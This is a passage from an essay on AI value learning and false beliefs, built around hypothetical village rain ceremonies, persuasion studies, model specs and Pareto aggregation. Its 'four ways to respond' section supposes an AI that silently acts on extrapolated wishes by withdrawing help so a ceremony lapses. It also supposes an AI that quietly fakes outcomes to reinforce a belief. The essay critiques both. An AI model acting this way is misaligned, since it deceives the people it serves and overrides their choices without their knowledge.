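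Armstrong points out that preferences like hers do not fit easily into the usual model of a planner and a reward function, because they concern her own future beliefs and preferences. She wants the belief itself to continue, so keeping only the feeling that comes with it would not satisfy her. Other people can enjoy a feeling that conflicts with what they believe, such as the danger they feel on a roller coaster they know is safe. A villager who enjoys sensing her ancestors nearby might likewise be able to learn that they are gone and still enjoy the feeling. If Armstrong's believer holds her faith as what Van Leeuwen calls religious credence, however, the evidence may threaten it less than she fears.

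Wei Dai worries more generally that people hold some false beliefs because they gain status from them. He mentions an otherwise intelligent and successful acquaintance who believed that two-thirds of humanity would die from taking COVID vaccines. Many people do not want to examine beliefs like this, and more time to reflect may not help, because they will use it to defend what they already think. People once showed their loyalty by going to church constantly and avoiding sceptics, and Wei Dai fears that they may one day show it by asking AI systems to make their beliefs permanent.

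A wish not to know can spread even if nobody has it at first. Suppose each person in the ancestor village can ask an AI system to block all sceptical arguments. Blocking them leads to worse decisions, which leave that person 2 units worse off. Anyone who doesn't block them looks disloyal and loses trust worth 5 units. Each villager therefore does better by blocking the arguments, whatever the others do. Once everyone has blocked them, nobody looks more loyal than anybody else, and each villager is 2 units worse off than if the option had never existed.

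Wei Dai's worry applies less to a learner that extrapolates people's wishes in its own model, since it doesn't need to wait for them to reflect. But if it lets each person choose how it extrapolates their wishes, those who want to look loyal may choose a method that never questions the ancestors. The learner would then mistake their fear of the neighbours for a considered preference for ignorance. It would do better to ask them in private whether they want the whole village to block sceptical arguments. Armstrong's believer might say yes, while someone whose only fear is looking disloyal would say no.

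## What an AI system should do with a correction, and who decides

A value learner may work out what villagers would want if they knew that their ceremony doesn't bring rain, and still not know what to do about it. Yudkowsky lists several ways to help Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. A helper could tell him, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let him open the wrong box so that he chooses more carefully next time. A helper who understands what Fred wants could do any of these, but Fred would probably be grateful for only some of them.

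### Four ways to respond to a rain ceremony

An AI system that works for the four villages has at least four options. It can help stage the ceremony, as requested. It can tell people that the ceremony doesn't affect the weather, offer them a well, and defer to their choice. It can, without telling anyone, act on the wish it has extrapolated by digging the well and withdrawing its help so that the ceremony lapses. Or it can dig the well and leave the ceremony alone.

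Suppose a well costs each village 4 units a year and guarantees water, which is worth 20. Without a well, the villages get water half the time, so the well adds 10 and has a net value of 6. The table shows each policy's actual yearly value compared with having neither a well nor a ceremony. The silent system in this example assumes that every village is like village A.

| Policy | A | B | C | D |
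|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the request as made | −3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Inform people about rain, then defer | 6 | 8 | 8 or 6 | 6 |
| Act silently on the extrapolated wish | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dig the well and leave the ceremony alone | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Serving the request is the worst policy in every village, because nobody gets any more water. The silent policy works well in village A but deprives villages B and C of a ceremony with a net value of 2.

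Leaving the ceremony alone works surprisingly well. Once the people of village A trust the well, they no longer need a way to make rain, so they drop the ceremony even if they still believe in it. Ending it for them would only make this happen sooner. If they took two years to trust the well, they would waste 6 units on ceremonies, whereas village B would lose 2 units every year without its ceremony. Village D drops its ceremony too, but reaches 8 only if the system also explains the benefit of a common planting date.

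The table leaves out the other effects of a false belief. People who still think a rainmaker controls the weather may beat him when their pasture dries up, and a well won't prevent that. A helper can also strengthen the belief. One of Yudkowsky's options was to move the diamond quietly into box A. Similarly, a system that could make rain might do so after every ceremony, and the villagers would conclude that the ceremony worked. They would be badly prepared if the system broke down.

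Informing people also has risks. It may destroy the trust in village C, and some believers would rather not know. But it lets villagers tell the system that it has misunderstood them, which the silent policy does not.

### Where extrapolation should stop

Yudkowsky thinks that a person helping a friend should not extrapolate the friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at such extrapolation and have an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. By this rule, a human adviser could offer the villagers a well but could not cancel their ceremony over their objections.

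Yudkowsky does not simply extend this rule to a very powerful AI system. He imagines a genie that explains why Fred's wish is dangerous but grants it anyway when Fred orders it to stop arguing. If the wish kills Fred, Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting it and shooting him. A rain ceremony is rarely that dangerous, so the example gives no reason to override the villagers about it, but it does support refusing if they ask for help finding and killing a sorcerer they blame for stopping the rain.

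When extrapolated wishes are far from people's present views, Yudkowsky wants an AI system to be slow to act on "do this" and quick to listen to "stop". In his example, humanity's distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody today could understand. That chance wouldn't justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that already exist.

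Yudkowsky uses "spread" to mean unpredictability in an extrapolated wish. For example, the two sisters learned the same facts in a different order, and one kept going to the ancestor rite while the other stopped. A learner that couldn't tell which sister's path the village would follow should not promote the rite, but it should object if someone wanted to burn the only copies of the songs. If a young AI system finds humanity's wishes too unpredictable, he wants it to leave the problem open and call a programmer, or to shut down safely, instead of guessing.

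One difficulty is that almost any instruction can be phrased as "stop". "Stop holding the ceremony" sounds cautious but would end something that people may be unable to revive. In his fuller statement, Yudkowsky would require less agreement to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. By that standard, abolishing the villagers' ceremony forever should require more agreement than preventing them from demolishing an ancient shrine, because it rules out every future in which they hold the ceremony, while protecting the shrine rules out very little.

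### How far a conversation can correct a belief

A system that informs people must be able to change their minds. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested whether a language model can do this in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Some then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against that evidence, while others discussed an unrelated topic with it.

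The arguments reduced belief in the theory by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. About a quarter of the people who heard them ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale. Participants also said they would be more willing to argue with other believers, but the researchers did not observe whether anyone did. They also did not test whether people had come to care about different things.

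A reduction of this size might not change what villagers do. People in village A think the ceremony raises the chance of rain by 0.3, which makes it worth 6 to them. If a conversation cut their estimate by a fifth, to 0.24, the ceremony would be worth 4.8, still more than its burden of 3. They would stop only if their estimate fell below 0.15. A value learner that saw them continue after the conversation could mistake village A for village B.

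Later experiments also give reasons for caution. Sehgal and colleagues (2025) found that conversations with chatbots raised hesitant parents' intentions to vaccinate their children, but no more than standard public-health messages did. This study also measured intentions, and earlier information campaigns have shown that people can learn the facts without changing their behaviour. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. If developers reward a system for changing minds, it may therefore replace one false belief with another.

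None of these experiments involved a belief tied to a ceremony. Someone who gives up a conspiracy theory in an online survey doesn't have to explain to her family why she will no longer attend a ceremony with them.

### The rules that companies publish

The January version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, allows Claude to answer a question within the framework of belief it assumes, if the context makes that framework clear. For instance, explaining what a religious teaching means to believers doesn't imply endorsing it. Claude could therefore explain each step of a rain ceremony without also explaining what causes rain. But if a villager sincerely asked whether the ceremony brings rain, Claude would have to answer honestly.

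The first version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, published in May 2024, told models to inform people without trying to influence them. In one simple example, the model informs the user and then defers. It has said that the Earth is roughly a sphere, and the user insists that it is flat. The recommended reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and the model is not there to persuade anyone.

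OpenAI has revised the document several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises". In October, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organised around five values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The update also added a default of following relevant social norms, which could conflict with human agency in a village where it is rude to question the ancestors.

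A harder case is a farmer who asks which day to hold the ceremony so that rain will reach her seedlings. Tradition may give a clear answer, such as the third day after the new moon. But she could lose the crop if she plans to leave the seedlings unwatered until then. An assistant could name the traditional day and add that she shouldn't count on rain afterward. She would still decide what to do, though she might find the warning disrespectful.

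Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers that several considerations already support, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Written rules also don't guarantee that an AI system will follow them. The current version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude may not always live up to the document's ideals.

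### When everyone agrees for incompatible reasons

The examples so far have treated each village as a single person. People in a real village have different beliefs and wishes, and a learner could try to avoid settling their disagreements by acting only when they all agree. Economists call a version of this idea the Pareto principle: if everyone in a group prefers one option to another, the group should too.

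*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) challenges the principle with the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5, so he should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five-sixths, or about 83%. Each is at least 85% sure he will win, so both prefer the duel. But they can't both be right, and no single estimate of their chances would make both want to fight. If each man thought his chance was 50%, he would value the duel at 0.5 − 2.5 = −2.

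The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin called this spurious unanimity. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he argues that agreement has no moral force for a group unless its members also share their reasons. The problem can arise even when each person's reasons are coherent, because it comes from combining them.

A rite can have the same problem. In a hypothetical valley, herders want rain for their pasture and farmers want dry weather for their harvest. Each group values the weather it wants at 20. The herders think the rite raises the chance of rain from 0.5 to 0.8, while the farmers think it lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.2. The rite has a burden of 3, so everyone puts its net value at 3 and votes for it. Yet any change in the weather that helped the herders would hurt the farmers equally. If they all learned that the rite does nothing, they would put its net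 value at −3.

Gilboa and colleagues propose that a group must follow its members' unanimous judgement only where the members agree on the relevant probabilities. They prove that this weaker rule holds exactly when the group's values and probabilities are each a weighted sum of its members'. With equal weights, the valley would put the chance of rain after the rite at 0.5 and reject the rite. They conclude that society can't justify a duel by pointing out that both men want it, but not that nobody should fight one.

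In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) later proposed a test that is easier to pass. An option passes if there is a single belief, even one nobody holds, that would lead everyone to prefer it. The duel and the valley's rite fail this test, but a deal in one of the paper's examples passes. An inventor thinks her company has a 90% chance of success and an investor thinks it has a 30% chance, but both would accept the deal at either figure.

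This test detects conflicting beliefs but not shared mistakes. Everyone in village A thinks the chance of rain after the ceremony is 0.8, so the ceremony passes. It would also pass if half the villagers credited the rain to their ancestors and half to a river goddess, although Mongin might object that they don't share their reasons. A learner that knows the true chance of rain can simply use it. The test is more useful for beliefs that nobody can check, such as whether the dead are content.

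People can even agree on a probability because each lacks what the others know. The 2024 article *Bayesian social aggregation* discusses this problem, which Mongin and Marcus Pivato call "complementary ignorance". Suppose two families plan a washing rite at a spring. Each knows of a different sign that the spring is poisoned, such as a dead goat or a strange smell, and each puts the chance of poison at 10%. If the chance was about 1 in 730 before either sign was known, and the signs are independent, a family that knew both would put it at 90%. Neither family has reasoned badly, and both agree to bathe. An AI system that talks to both could warn them if it doesn't treat their agreement as a reason to stop asking.

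### People who bear the burden without agreeing

Even genuine agreement among adults leaves out people who have no say. Suppose a rite has a net value of 2 for each of 100 adults and −8 for each of 20 children. The adults gain 200 in total and the children lose 160, so a system that added up everyone's interests would support the rite.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss other ways to combine people's judgements. They suggest that, to decide whether an AI system's output is harmful, developers might consult the people it affects most, who also tend to know more about the harm. When people seriously disagree, developers might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly. This would protect the children in the rite, but without limits it would also let one villager who hates drumming stop the drumming for everyone. The two cases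 differ because the villager can stay at home, while a child can't leave a rite that adults perform on her body.

A baby has no beliefs for a value learner to correct. Yudkowsky notes that society treats parents and children as an exception to the rule against doing more to someone than they have agreed to, because parents have to judge what is good for a child. But a false belief can distort that judgement. Parents who wrongly think an operation protects their daughter may have the same aim as a well-informed parent, which is to keep her safe.

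A learner could instead ask what the child will think as an adult. This is better than asking only the parents, but people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out. For example, the infibulated Sudanese women thought their slow urination was normal. An adult's acceptance of what happened to her is therefore weak evidence that it was good for her. If a rite can't be undone and nothing urgent depends on it, waiting until she can decide lets her accept or refuse it. Teaching her the ceremony's songs doesn't raise the same problem, because she can stop singing them.

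### Alternatives to extrapolating preferences

Some researchers think preferences, even well-informed ones, are the wrong thing for an AI system to aim at. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that informed preferences are a partial solution when people change their minds because they have learned something. But people also change by taking up an art, adopting a new way of life or adjusting to oppression. Their later preferences are then no better informed than their earlier ones, so information alone can't settle which preferences an assistant should serve.

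Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to the standards of its role. A good general assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants, admits that some choices have no best answer, and helps people choose for themselves while respecting the interests of others. This settles some questions about the ceremony without any extrapolation. A system that the village has asked to record its songs doesn't need to bring up the weather, but one that plans the water supply must not count on the ceremony to fill the reservoir, and it should say so if anyone asks.

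The main problem is deciding what the standards are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want society to work this out collectively. But in some villages, people may think a good assistant never contradicts an elder, and the younger villagers may disagree.

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) propose "thick models of value", which build in some account of what a value is. They object that a ranking of preferences doesn't record why someone prefers one thing to another, so it can't distinguish a value from an addiction or from social pressure. Asking what people would prefer with "full information" doesn't solve this, because someone must first decide what counts as full information. They also point out that in some settings bowing is what it means to show respect, which is lost if bowing is described as a reward for the person who bows or as a means to some benefit.

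In one version of their approach, values are criteria that people use to make choices and that are "not merely instrumental". An interviewer, which can be a language model, asks people what they pay attention to when a choice matters to them. Participants in an early study were asked how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Those who might have offered a slogan for or against abortion could instead say that they paid attention to whether a reply was kind or supportive.

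A villager in the same kind of interview might say that she pays attention to whether the ceremony brings rain, whether every family gets fed and whether the singers listen to one another. The interviewer would set aside the rain, because the villager wants it for her crops, and keep the rest. This method works well for village B, but it would miss the planting date in village D, because nobody there pays attention to it. It might also exclude village C's trust, if people there want it only for the help it brings.

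The filter doesn't remove every false belief either. Someone who attends to her ancestors' contentment does so for its own sake, so it would count as a value. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that people would agree if they only understood one another and the facts. They cite Yudkowsky's proposal as one example of this idea. They think societies work despite deep disagreements by having ways to resolve or prevent conflicts. One of these is a shared sense of what is appropriate, which people maintain through approval and disapproval. Leibo and colleagues worry that aiming for alignment may lead one group to impose its values on others.

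On this account, an AI system should find out how the village settles disputes and work through those procedures, rather than calculate what the whole village would want if everyone were fully informed. If believers and sceptics disagree about the ceremony, they might hold it every second year, or let the sceptics contribute food without attending. Leibo and colleagues also argue that no individual acting alone can change a norm among strangers, although people can do so together. A system that corrected villagers' beliefs one by one in private might therefore change many minds without changing the ceremony.

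A community's sense of what is appropriate can be cruel, and Leibo and colleagues accept that it can stabilise bad behaviour. Where nearly every family cut its daughters, cutting was appropriate in Leibo and colleagues' sense, and the girls had little influence over the procedures that might have ended it. A system that follows local norms still needs an independent reason to protect the people those norms harm.

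### Religious values and secular designers

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued in 2022 that alignment researchers largely ignore religion. He estimated that more than 80% of people are religious. But in a 2019 survey of effective altruists, many of whom work in AI safety, 86% of respondents were atheist, agnostic or non-religious. Miller thinks alignment researchers tend to picture human values as preferences about survival, goods and convenience.

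For a devout Christian or Muslim, Miller wrote, nothing an AI system does in this life could matter even a trillionth as much as reaching heaven. But a learner can't get feedback from the dead about who got there. A devout Buddhist may want to escape from all preferences. Miller thinks researchers who can't build systems that serve such values haven't solved alignment. He calls himself an atheist and says he is no more than 70% confident in any of his arguments.

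The number of religious people is a good reason not to design AI systems as if everyone were secular, especially systems that extrapolate what people would want if they "knew more". If the designers of such a system assume that no god exists, it could discard the most important values of most of humanity in one step. Rainfall records can show that a ceremony doesn't bring rain, but no comparable records exist for heaven, so a learner can correct the belief about rain without claiming to know whether heaven exists.

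Miller's demand that AI systems help people reach heaven is less convincing. Many believers think salvation depends on their own faith or on God's mercy, and would not want a machine to secure it for them. They may still want help studying scripture, finding time to pray or caring for the poor, and an AI system can provide that without deciding whether their religion is true.

Wei Dai replied to Miller with the opposite worry, that AI systems might serve religious values blindly and lock people into their present beliefs because those people seem to value faith. He tentatively suggested that if researchers understood good reasoning well enough, AI systems could encourage people to practise it, which might lead them to give up false beliefs. This would be more respectful than changing their beliefs directly, but people would have to accept the system as a teacher. A devout villager might take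 such lessons from her priest but refuse them from a system she thinks unbelievers designed.
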